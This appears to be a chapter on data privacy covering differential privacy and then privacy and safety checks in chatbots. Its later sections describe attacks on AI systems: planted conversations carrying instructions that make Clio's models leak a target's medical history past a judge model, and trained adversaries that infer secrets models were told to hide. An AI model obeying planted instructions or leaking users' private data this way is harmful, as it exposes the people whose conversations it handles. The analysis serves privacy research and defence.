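The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and e is a constant, about 2.718. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so changing one record can make a result about 10% more likely. When ε and δ are both zero, the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless.

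The number δ (delta) allows for rare results that break the ratio limit. The definition is called *pure* differential privacy when δ is zero and *approximate* otherwise. A large δ can ruin the guarantee. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) note in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* that with n people in the data, a δ of 1/n still allows a mechanism that publishes one random person's record, so publishers usually choose a far smaller δ. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that the guarantee is meaningful when δ is smaller than about ε²/n, which is one in a hundred million for a million people and an ε of 0.1.

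Authors define "differ in one record" in two ways. Some let D′ have one record more or fewer than D, while others keep the number of records fixed and change the contents of one. Changing a record amounts to removing it and adding another, so a mechanism that is ε-differentially private in the first sense may be only 2ε-differentially private in the second. The calculations below use the second sense unless they mention adding a record.

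Pure differential privacy rules out any mechanism without randomness, unless it always gives the same output. If a deterministic program gives different outputs for two data sets, then changing the first into the second one record at a time must change the output at some step. At that step, a single record lowers the probability of the old output from one to zero, which no finite ε allows. The programs that made the hospital's table k-anonymous had no randomness, so none of them could meet this definition.

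### Randomised response

The simplest differentially private mechanism predates the definition of differential privacy. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, a way to ask survey questions that people might not want to answer honestly. Suppose a company asks its staff whether they have ever stolen from it. Each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, the employee tells the truth. If it lands tails, the employee tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

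Half of all answers are honest by design, and half of the rest happen to be true, so each answer is true with probability 3/4. An employee who has stolen says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and for "no" it is 1/3, so the mechanism is differentially private with ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) and δ = 0.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee, Nora, has stolen. The odds are 1 to 9. If Nora answers "yes", the manager should multiply the odds by 3, which gives 3 to 9, or 25%. If she answers "yes" again in a second survey with new coin tosses, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. No single answer can raise a suspicion of 10% above 25%, and no two answers can raise it above 50%. A single "no" would reduce it to about 3.6%.

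The survey still yields useful statistics. If 200 of 1,000 employees have stolen, about 150 of them will say "yes", and so will about 200 of the other 800. An analyst who receives 350 "yes" answers can subtract the 250 expected if nobody had stolen, then double the result to get 200. The coin tosses typically create an error of about 27 people in this estimate. In a survey of 100,000, the typical error would be about 270 people, a much smaller share of the total.

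The error can be far smaller if the employees trust someone to collect their true answers and publish only a noisy total. Dwork's 2006 paper describes how to choose the noise. The publisher works out the most that one person could change the true result, which Dwork calls its *sensitivity*, and scales the noise to match. For a count, the sensitivity is one. To get the same ε as in the survey, the publisher can use noise that makes an error one person larger a third as likely. Nora's answer then changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most 3, and the typical error is only about 1.3 people.

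The same method works for many counts at once. If a hospital publishes the number of patients with each of fifty diagnoses, and each patient has one diagnosis, adding a patient changes only one of the fifty numbers. The hospital can therefore add the same amount of noise to each number as it would to a single count.

### What the adversary can conclude

The ceiling of 25% assumes that the manager learned nothing else about Nora from the survey. If her colleagues' answers suggest that 60% of her department has stolen, the manager might suspect her with 60% confidence even if she had refused to take part. Her own "yes" would raise this to at most 82%. The earlier rise from 10% to 60% would come from her colleagues' answers.

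The Bayesian reading of differential privacy, as a limit on an adversary's beliefs, therefore has to separate what the adversary learns from the data about people in general from what a person's own record adds. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) discusses several ways to do so. One is to assume that the adversary already knows every record except Nora's, and so can't learn anything new from her colleagues' answers. Another is to assume that people's records are independent of each other. Either assumption allows a direct comparison between the adversary's prior and posterior, but an adversary who knows that much is unusual, and people's records are often not independent.

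A third way is to compare the adversary's posterior with the counterfactual baseline, which is the posterior without Nora's record. Ganta and colleagues prove that under pure differential privacy, the probabilities that these two posteriors give to any statement differ by at most e^ε − 1, whatever the adversary knew beforehand. For an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 0.105. For the survey's ε of 1.1, the formula gives about 2, which is no limit because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The calculation with odds is more informative in that case.

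*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) applies this comparison to the 2020 United States census, which used differential privacy. The attacker in its analysis may have any beliefs about the population, including that one resident's record is related to another's. This matters for a census because neighbours and relatives often resemble each other.

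Sarwate and colleagues also state the guarantee without priors. Their adversary has to decide between two possible versions of one person's record and can make two kinds of mistake, like accusing an honest employee or clearing a thief. If both mistakes are equally likely, each has a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^ε) under differential privacy with δ at zero. In the survey, this minimum is one in four, the same as the probability that an answer is false. With an ε of 0.1, it is about 47%, so the adversary can do little better than a coin toss.

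### Later processing and repeated releases

Once a publisher has released a differentially private result, nobody can weaken its guarantee by analysing it further, unless they go back to the original data. Researchers call this property *post-processing immunity*. Suppose a program reads the noisy number of thefts and prints "high" or "low". It prints "high" exactly when the number falls in a certain set, and the definition already limits how much one record can change the probability of the number falling in that set. The same argument works for any program, including one that combines the number with an electoral roll or uses a technique nobody has invented yet.

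Differential privacy also protects against attacks like Sweeney's, which match records with outside sources. Dwork and Roth explain that it is a property of the mechanism and does not depend on what else the adversary knows. Researchers identified Netflix subscribers in a supposedly anonymous set of film ratings by comparing it with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. If Netflix had published only differentially private results, someone comparing them with the reviews would have learned hardly any more about a subscriber than if that subscriber's ratings had been left out.

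Repeated releases weaken the guarantee, but by a known amount. Dwork and Roth describe a *differencing attack* on a medical database that answers only questions about large groups. An analyst asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second exact answer from the first reveals whether X has the trait. Refusing to answer suspicious pairs of questions is unreliable, because a refusal can itself reveal the answer. Also, if the questions can be complicated enough, no program can recognise every such pair.

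With noisy counts, the database can answer both questions. If each answer is differentially private with a given ε, the two together are differentially private with 2ε. In general, k releases that each satisfy differential privacy with ε and δ together satisfy it with kε and kδ. This is why a factor of 3 became a factor of 9 with Nora's two answers. The rule applies even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

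Composition also applies to publishers that don't coordinate. The intersection attack on Ben worked because two hospitals independently published tables that were each acceptable on their own. If both had published differentially private counts, their guarantees would have added up in the same way. Ben would still have lost some privacy with each release, but he could have calculated a limit on the total loss.

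Adding up every ε is often too pessimistic, because the random noise in different releases will rarely all favour the same conclusion. Under *strong composition*, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, if the publisher accepts a small extra δ. A thousand releases with an ε of 0.01 each add up to 10 by the simple rule, but to less than 2 under strong composition with an extra δ of one in a million. The difference matters for machine learning, where a program may consult the same data thousands of times.

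Overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy, whatever method is used to protect the data. Dwork and Roth call this the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. Differential privacy lets a publisher decide in advance how much total privacy loss to allow and stop answering when the loss reaches that limit.

### Could a different definition do as well?

The definition protects Nora even from an adversary who knows, or has chosen, every record but hers. Few real adversaries know so much, so some researchers have proposed weaker definitions that give protection only for typical data. In *Differential privacy from axioms*, Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025) investigated whether such a definition could differ materially from differential privacy and still be useful. They considered any *privacy measure*, meaning a rule that gives each algorithm a score of zero or more, with lower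 scores for more private algorithms. An algorithm counts as private if its score is at most 1.

They then set four requirements, or axioms, for a reasonable measure. To justify each axiom, they showed what a measure could accept if it met only the other three.

| Axiom | What it requires | What could count as private without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Reordering the records, or replacing their values by a fixed rule before the algorithm runs, must not worsen the score | Publishing the first half of the records, or publishing all of them whenever at least 60% are identical |
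| No blatant non-privacy | A private algorithm must not let anyone recover 90% of a set of records that were hard to guess | Publishing everything |
| Strong composition | The score for several releases together must grow more slowly than the number of releases | Publishing the first half of the records |
| Linear scaling | Given k times as much data, some equally capable algorithm must have a score about k times lower | Publishing the first half of the records |

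Their main theorem is that if a measure satisfies all four axioms, then for every algorithm that is private under that measure, there is a differentially private algorithm that can do the same statistical work with a similar rate of failure, provided it has more data. Approximate differential privacy also satisfies the axioms, once its two numbers are combined into a single score.

The proof starts with an algorithm whose output depends heavily on which sample of data it receives. Shuffling the labels of the possible records in different ways before it runs produces many versions of the algorithm. By the preprocessing axiom, each version is as private as the original. But each one reveals a little about the sample, and together they reveal nearly all of it, which the second axiom forbids. Strong composition then implies that the original algorithm cannot have had a very low score. So any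 algorithm with a low enough score must give similar outputs for different samples, and the linear scaling axiom means that using more data can achieve such a score. A slightly modified version of a 2023 result by Pitassi and a different group of researchers then turns such a stable algorithm into a differentially private one.

The extra data may be considerable. If strong composition works as well as it does for differential privacy, and the records can take enough different values, an algorithm that needs n records has a counterpart that needs roughly n², so a thousand records become about a million. The formal bound, which also covers records that can take fewer values, grows at least as fast as the sixth power of n. For a thousand records that is 10^18, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A hospital with a thousand patients could not supply the extra records, so a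 weaker definition might still be useful in practice even though the two kinds of algorithm are equivalent in theory.

The theorem is also narrower than the phrase "equivalent to differential privacy" suggests. It guarantees that a differentially private substitute exists for the original algorithm, which may itself violate differential privacy. The substitute may take impractically long to run. The result concerns approximate differential privacy, because pure differential privacy lacks strong composition and so fails the axioms. Several of the weaker definitions that motivated the work also lack strong composition. The theorem does not show that these are equivalent to differential privacy, and the case against them depends on whether one accepts strong composition as a requirement.

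Finally, Blanc and colleagues consider only tasks in which an algorithm learns from independent samples of a population. Their theorem does not apply to a secret such as the sauce company's recipe, since the company has only one recipe and can't make it more private by collecting others.

### Records that depend on each other

Independence also affects what differential privacy can promise. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) discusses a mother and son who are considering a survey about a genetic disease. If the mother has the disease, her son is more likely to have it, so both of their records carry information about her. Changing her record alone can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, but changing whether she has the disease could change both records, and so change the probability by a factor of up to e^(2ε). With the survey's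 ε of 1.1, a 10% suspicion that she has the disease could rise to 50% after one release.

Some researchers have concluded that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records, while others say it assumes nothing. Tschantz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to confusing correlation with causation. Differential privacy limits how much changing one input record can affect the mechanism's output, without any assumption about the population. The definition does not limit how strongly the output is correlated with a fact about a person. An adversary can learn a mother's diagnosis from her son's record, much as the adversary learned Terry Gross's height from other women's heights.

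*Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) cites a proof that, when records are independent, differential privacy is equivalent to limiting how much any possible output can reveal about each record. This equivalence is not guaranteed when records depend on each other.

The gap widens with the number of related records. Suppose ten people share a house and an attacker knows that a contagious disease has infected either all of them or none. The town's true case count then differs by ten between the two possibilities. If the town publishes a differentially private count, the attacker's odds can change by a factor of up to e^(10ε), which is about 2.7 if ε is 0.1 and about 60,000 if ε is 1.1. In a 2006 paper, Dwork gives the same formula for groups and treats the weaker protection as intended, because the statistics are meant to reveal facts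 about large groups.

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, who had helped design ℓ-diversity, used similar cases to argue against the claim that differential privacy needs no assumptions about data. Their *no-free-lunch theorem* applies to any mechanism useful enough to distinguish reliably between some possible data sets. For each such mechanism, the data could have arisen in a way that lets an attacker learn a sensitive fact almost for certain, when before they could only guess it at random. For example, if an attacker knows that either almost nobody or almost everybody in a town has a disease, even a rough count of cases would reveal whether a particular resident is likely to be ill.

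A defender of differential privacy can answer that the count would have revealed this without the resident's record, so this case is no different from the study that harmed Mary. That answer works for the town, but Kifer and Machanavajjhala also give examples in which taking part leaves traces outside a person's own record. Someone who joins a social network may introduce two friends to each other, and the link between those friends stays in the data after the person's own entry is removed. Comparing the data with and without that entry therefore understates the effect of joining. To work out what the data would have looked like if the person had never joined, the publisher has to know something about how the data came about.

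### Choosing ε and deciding what to protect

The definition does not specify which ε a publisher should choose. The table below shows what different values of ε mean for an adversary whose suspicion would have been 10% without the person's true record. The calculations set δ to zero and use the simple rule for repeated releases, which adds up their ε values.

| ε for each release | Largest change in the odds from one release | Highest suspicion after one release | Highest suspicion after ten releases |
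|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 times | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 10.9% | 23% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 23% | 99.96% |
| 5 | 148 times | 94% | almost 100% |

These are upper limits, and most adversaries will learn much less. But an ε of 5 still allows an adversary to become nearly certain, so anyone who relies on the data being safe needs a reason beyond the definition. Dwork called the choice of ε "a social question" in 2011, complicated by the privacy people lose to many analyses and databases over a lifetime. A smaller ε makes the statistics noisier, and the University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* observes that practical applications tend to favour accuracy. The same lecture raises a problem of fairness, because noise that hides one person also hides small groups, whose needs the statistics might otherwise have shown.

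The publisher must also decide what counts as one record. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* mentions systems that protect a single action by a user, or whether a user made a trip in a given week, instead of everything about the user. Suppose a transport company protects each week's travel with an ε of 0.1. Someone who wants to know whether Nora made a trip last Monday learns little from the published data. But someone who wants to know whether she commutes to a particular clinic can use a whole year of records, for which the guarantee weakens to an ε of 5.2 (52 times 0.1). The company could truthfully advertise an ε of 0.1 while giving Nora almost no guarantee about her commute.

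## When language models judge whether text leaks a secret

Companies that run chatbots also want to publish what they learn from private records, but their records are conversations, which have no columns to generalise or count. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a tool called Clio to learn what people do with Claude without its researchers reading the conversations. Anthropic compares Clio to Google Trends, which shows what the public is searching for. Clio relies mainly on language models to remove private details, and a judge model checks the result.

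### How Clio protects users

In Clio, a small language model describes each conversation in a sentence or two, for example as a request for help with a broken dishwasher. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and other identifying details. A program then groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence summary. Finally, the judge scores each summary from 1, for text that could identify someone, to 5, for text with no identifying details. Clio removes any summary that scores 1 or 2.

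The minimum size acts like k in k-anonymity. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes the resemblance and adds that Clio's exact guarantee is hard to state because it depends on how well the language models follow their instructions. Clio's designers had already written that its rich descriptions made formal guarantees difficult to apply.

### An attack with planted conversations

The attack on k-anonymity that fills the target's group with fake records also works on Clio, as Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed in *Cliopatra* (2026). Their adversary wants to learn which disease a particular person has mentioned to the chatbot. The adversary knows the person's age, sex and one symptom, as well as which models Clio uses and its minimum cluster size. They also have a list of 47 diseases that includes the right one, and can open a few accounts and read the published summaries.

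The adversary plants one fewer conversation than the minimum cluster size, all about a patient with the target's age, sex and symptom. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster is just large enough for Clio to publish. Otherwise Clio discards it. The planted conversations also contain instructions that get Clio's models to include the target's medical history in the summary.

Annamalai and colleagues ran this attack on their own copy of Clio rather than on Anthropic's live system. For each of 100 invented patients, they mixed one medical conversation with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. A language model that saw only a patient's age, sex and symptom guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time.

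The results depended heavily on which models ran Clio. In the most cautious version of the attack, the adversary named a disease only after finding a summary that matched the target. With Qwen models, it named a disease for 65 of the 100 patients and was wrong once. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, it named a disease for only 17 but was right every time.

The attack also exposed a smaller share of patients as the number of conversations grew. When the adversary knew five symptoms and Claude models ran Clio, the attack exposed 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. But the adversary's answers for that 2% were all correct, compared with 53% of guesses from the symptoms alone, and privacy rules exist to protect the few people an attack exposes as well as the average user.

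### Why the judge missed the leaks

Annamalai and colleagues tested the judge separately on 163 summaries from which the adversary had extracted a disease. These summaries explicitly stated patients' ages, sexes or symptoms. The judge gave more than half of them a 5 and none a 1 or 2. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge for every version of Clio made no difference.

The judge explained its high scores by saying that the summaries contained no names or places, that age and sex are common details, and that the symptoms were generic. That reasoning is sound for a stranger, since thousands of people might fit a summary about a 47-year-old man with breathing trouble and a history of lung cancer. The adversary, however, already knows who the man is and that Clio would have discarded the cluster without his conversation, and neither fact appears in the summary the judge read.

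Annamalai and colleagues argue that Clio's promise of privacy covers ages and diseases, although its instructions mention only details such as names and phone numbers. They say that the list of details ends with "and so on", and that the paper introducing Clio claims to protect much more. They also extracted secret access keys for software from 56 of 100 invented conversations about programming, although the invented users made the attack easier by asking for the key to stay exactly as written.

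Anthropic could tell the judge to reject any summary that combines an age with a symptom, but Annamalai and colleagues also built a disguised version of the attack that kept personal details out of at least 85% of the summaries. The adversary still made no mistakes and, with Claude models, named a disease for 25% of patients, down from 26% with the undisguised attack. To stop this version, a judge would have to reject summaries that look harmless to anyone but the person who planted the conversations.

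### Anthropic's audit and the reply

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic commented on its feasibility, acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring measures such as better filters and restricted access to Clio. Anthropic then announced, in *Enabling independent research* (2026), the results of a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only the summaries and counts, which Anthropic has also published. The company now calls Clio "Anthropic Insights" and hopes to expand the programme.

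Before publishing, Anthropic gave the summaries to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify someone. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's summary repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic planned to make the minimum number of users per cluster much higher.

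The specialists in this audit worked from finished summaries, so unlike the adversary in *Cliopatra*, they could not plant conversations. Anthropic discusses this attack but judges the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider would not know a study's question or dates until it was over. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled, form a large enough cluster, and get past both the judge and a human reviewer.

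Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn about a study in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic's analysis covers outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who misuse a study's design, but not a person who does both. The attack might require millions of planted conversations, but Annamalai and colleagues cite an Anthropic misuse report as evidence that malicious actors already operate on that scale.

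Anthropic's argument is more convincing for attacks on a single target. Suppose a study includes one conversation in a hundred. To get 49 planted conversations into it, an adversary would have to plant about 4,900, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1% chance of selection, however many the adversary planted. But this protection comes entirely from the sampling, not from the judge. In *Research highlight*, Damien Desfontaines, who blogs as Ted, similarly thinks Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic samples the conversations and keeps the results to itself. He criticises the company, however, for a privacy analysis that relied on neither precaution. Anthropic has since published the pilot's summaries, so sampling is the only one of the two precautions that still applies to them.

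### Urania and the puzzle of a large ε

Researchers at Google, including Kairouz, designed Urania to do the same job as Clio with differential privacy. Urania adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and a program adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes the summary from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation.

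A planted instruction can therefore change the keywords for its own conversation, but it never reaches the model that writes the summary. Because of post-processing immunity, nothing that model writes can weaken the guarantee. Planted conversations can't weaken it either.

This protection makes Urania's summaries less complete. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in them. With no noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics. In the loosest private setting, where the ε values for its parts add up to 17, it covered 72%. In the strictest, it covered only 8%, even though the ε values add up to 5, which is still a weak guarantee.

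Annamalai and colleagues repeated their attack on a simplified version of Urania that used the list of diseases as its keywords. The table gives the attack's precision, the share of the adversary's answers that were correct.

| Models running the system | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| Llama | 100% | 58% | 35% |
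| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

An ε of 25 guarantees almost nothing, so this result doesn't show that the semantic definition succeeded where the judge failed. It allows one conversation to multiply the adversary's odds by up to e^25, which is about 70 billion. An adversary who thought all 47 diseases equally likely would start with odds of 1 to 46 on the right one, and could finish with odds of more than a billion to one without violating the guarantee. Even so, the noise made about half or more of the adversary's answers wrong.

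The noise helped because it sometimes put a disease in the summary that nobody in the cluster had mentioned. With an ε of about 4 for a single count, the noise turns a zero into one or more about one time in fifty. At that rate, roughly one of the 46 diseases that nobody mentioned will still appear by chance, and the adversary cannot tell it from the disease that someone did mention. Urania also has to divide its total ε between the clustering and the keywords, so each count is noisier than it would be with the full ε.

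These precision figures are therefore evidence about only one attack, as the Imperial College audit was. A stronger attack might do better against the same noise, and the formal limit at ε = 25 would not rule that out. Annamalai and colleagues say they chose such large values of ε for comparison with Clio's judge, and that these values would probably not protect well enough in the worst case.

A much smaller ε is possible in practice. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini chatbot to make or edit images. It published statistics on about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, which can raise a suspicion of 10% only to about 10.4%. The researchers selected the conversations at random, which probably accounts for much of the reduction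 in ε. Random selection protects Clio's users too, but Anthropic has not used it to calculate a limit.

Even this guarantee covers only a single conversation, so it weakens for anyone with many conversations in the sample, as the transport company's weekly guarantee did for Nora's commute. Liu and colleagues list protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

### Secrets that never appear in the text

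Clio's summaries did contain the diseases, and the judge underestimated what the adversary could learn from them. A judge can also fail when the text does not contain the secret in any form. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the adversary worked out PINs from lists of random numbers, but needed a copy of the model to do so. Fairoze and colleagues show that sending messages to the model can be enough.

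They describe the attack as a *predicate inference game*. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about the hidden text in a model's input, such as whether it mentions a pregnancy. A challenger picks the hidden text at random. The adversary sends the model a limited number of permitted messages, reads the replies and answers the question. Before the game, adversaries can practise on the same public model with hidden texts of their own, for which they know the right answers, to learn how likely each kind of reply is when the answer is yes and when it is no. The best strategy is then to choose the answer that makes the observed replies more likely.

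Fairoze and colleagues gave secret numbers to eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and told the models never to reveal or hint at the numbers. They first asked each model for its secret in five direct ways, repeating this with four different secrets, and the models refused all 160 requests. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of random numbers, and trained small language models to work out the secret from the replies.

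| Length of the secret | Best results | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100% for six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% of individual digits |

These results are for the best request and method in each case. For two-digit secrets, the adversary had also practised on every number in the test, which a real adversary could do too, since there are only a hundred. The 82% came from an adversary who guessed one digit at a time and used each guess in the next request. With fixed requests, the figure was 44%.

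Two models resisted the attack when the secrets were longer. The adversary recovered 99% of one-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% from GPT-5.4 nano, but when the secrets had four or more digits, it did no better than chance overall against either model.

In these tests, requests for numbers revealed far more than requests for stories or recipes. But Fairoze and colleagues also tried 178 messages that real people had sent to chatbots, using a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies before the adversary saw them. Random guessing would identify the secret 10% of the time. The adversary identified it 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, using the wording of the replies, and 41% of the time for GPT-5.4, using features such as their length.

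Fairoze and colleagues compared a trained adversary with a judge model, using 15 stored memories about the life of one invented user. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of the memories and asked it to do routine tasks, such as writing an email. The adversary had to decide from the output whether a particular memory had been in the input. They scored the adversary and the judge by *advantage*, which is how often each said yes when the memory was in the input minus how often it said yes when the memory was not. The adversary's advantage was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a judge that looked for any mention of the memory.

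In one case, Claude wrote an email to a performance review committee about changes in the user's productivity. The judge detected a memory about taking four days off work to attend court, because the email mentioned it. Only the trained adversary detected that Claude had also seen a memory about reading two books on adoption, which the email did not mention.

The gap between 0.319 and 0.058 partly reflects how rarely the judge reported that a memory was present. It detected 8.2% of the memories that were present, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. At the same false-alarm rate, the trained adversary detected 14%, which is 1.7 times as many but still leaves most undetected. The adversary could detect only whether a memory was present, and the test covered one user and one model.

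The trained adversary was itself a small language model, and it read the same emails as the judge. It did better because training on Claude's writing with and without each memory had taught it something about the mechanism that produced the emails. The judge had only the emails and the memory to look for.

### How hiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues suspect that telling a model to keep a number secret helps reveal it. If the model avoids writing 42, that number will be unusually rare in its lists, and a reader with enough lists can notice the gap, much as a reader of Holtzman and West's stories could notice the missing lighthouse. Fairoze and colleagues call this avoidance *suppression*. To measure it, they divide how often the model writes the secret number by how often the number would appear by chance, then subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means the model never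 writes the number.

Several results support this explanation. When the hidden text also contained other numbers of the same length that the model had not been told to protect, the adversary could not recover them. The adversary identified 64% of the digits of a two-digit secret when Claude Opus 4.6 had a long, emphatic confidentiality policy, but only 5%, which is below chance, when it had a one-line request to keep the number private. The adversary had practised only with a third wording, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop. Whatever the wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never wrote the secret number, and its output always leaked it.

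Across the eight models, those that suppressed their secrets more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But this mostly reflects the difference between models that leaked a lot and models that barely leaked. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secrets slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 did, yet leaked less. Some leaks also remained after the researchers deleted every digit, and a gap in the numbers can't easily explain those. Suppression is probably one of several causes of the leaks.

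The attack on numbers also assumes that the adversary knows the secret's length and that the model's instructions single out a particular value to protect. A general request to be discreet gives the model no specific number to avoid. The adversary also has to know which model is in use and pay to practise on it. For Claude Opus 4.6, practice cost about $134 for two-digit secrets and about $5,000 for the best attack on four-digit ones, but the trained adversary then works on every user of that model.

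The attack was less effective on most models in a more realistic setting. Fairoze and colleagues also tested it with two-digit secrets that the adversary had not practised on. When they moved the secret from a prominent instruction to one line of a user's memory file, among other numbers, exact recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 54% before and 60% after.

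To remove the leak, a developer would have to make the model's replies about equally likely whatever the secret is. If the secret is a short number, the developer could train the model to write every such number equally often. Fairoze and colleagues do not know how to do the same for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the phrases that a pregnancy or a lawsuit might influence. If the task does not require the secret, keeping it out of the model's input avoids the problem.

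A judge model can still be useful if the developer trains it on the system it has to check, as Fairoze and colleagues did with their adversary. The developer can plant known secrets and measure how many the judge recovers. A high score proves that the system leaks, but a low score may only mean that the attack was weak. Liu and colleagues had already tested whether a simplified Clio's output revealed the presence of a single conversation. Annamalai and colleagues describe that attack as mostly ineffective, even though it assumed an adversary who knew every other conversation. The adversary in Annamalai and colleagues' own attack knew far less about the other conversations but could add conversations to the data.

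## Defining harmful content by the text of the output

Companies also try to stop their models from writing threats, abuse and instructions for crimes, usually by describing the text they forbid. OpenAI, for example, offers developers a free moderation model that checks text and images for thirteen kinds of content, listed in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). "Illicit" content includes advice on doing something illegal, and even the phrase "how to shoplift" would fit. Abuse of a religious group counts as "hate", while similar abuse of chess players is "harassment". None of these definitions mentions what a reader already knows or could find elsewhere.

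The moderation model is more accurate for some categories than for others. In tests from September 2024, it scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, on a scale where 1 means it ranks every offending text above every acceptable one. In its current guide, OpenAI advises developers to treat the model's results as signals, not automatic decisions. For instance, the model can flag a refusal for discussing the harmful thing someone asked for.

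A classifier like this learns the rule from examples that people have labelled, not from the written policy, so a developer who changes the policy has to train the classifier again. The judge model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) takes the policy as input along with the text, so a developer can change the rule by editing the policy. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and OpenAI has published ready-made policies for teenage users on subjects such as dangerous challenges.

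OpenAI found that these flexible checks can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples, and its own used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well judge models apply several policies at once. The larger public model got every policy right for 46.3% of texts, and OpenAI's internal model did so for 52.2%. A single mistake on any policy counted as a failure, so these figures understate the accuracy on individual policies.

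Anthropic uses classifiers that read both the requests to its model Claude Fable 5 and the model's replies. If a classifier detects a biology task that Anthropic wants to restrict, a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic trains the classifiers on data based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology. Anthropic then rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses, such as interpreting lab results, and retrained the classifier. In tests, this reduced the number of biology requests diverted to the less capable model by about 85%.

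Anthropic's reason for having these classifiers is semantic. It believes Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else, which is a comparison with what the user could do without the model. But the rules describe kinds of content, and the same content can serve opposite purposes. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may ask for the same help. Anthropic therefore continues to divert virology and toxicology requests. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it also deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless.

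### Grading the reply

OpenAI used to train its models to decide from a request whether to answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this method with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. The older model o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced *safe-completion training*, which grades the model's reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of safety research that takes this approach.

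The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then answers many requests and receives a reward for each reply. One grader scores the reply's safety, s, from 0 for a severe policy violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as direct answers. The reward is h × s. A complete answer with h = 1 gets 0 if it is a severe violation (s = 0) and 0.5 if it is a borderline one (s = 0.5). A general answer with h = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.7, so the model learns to prefer it.

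For illegal activities, the policy forbids "meaningful facilitation", a reply that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. It allows a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft but not detailed instructions. How far a reply lowers the barrier depends on what its reader already knows and can look up, but the graders see only the request and the reply. They can judge only from that text, although the definition sounds semantic because it concerns what someone could do with the reply.

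| System | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | Text or images | An overall flag, plus a yes or no and a confidence score for each category |
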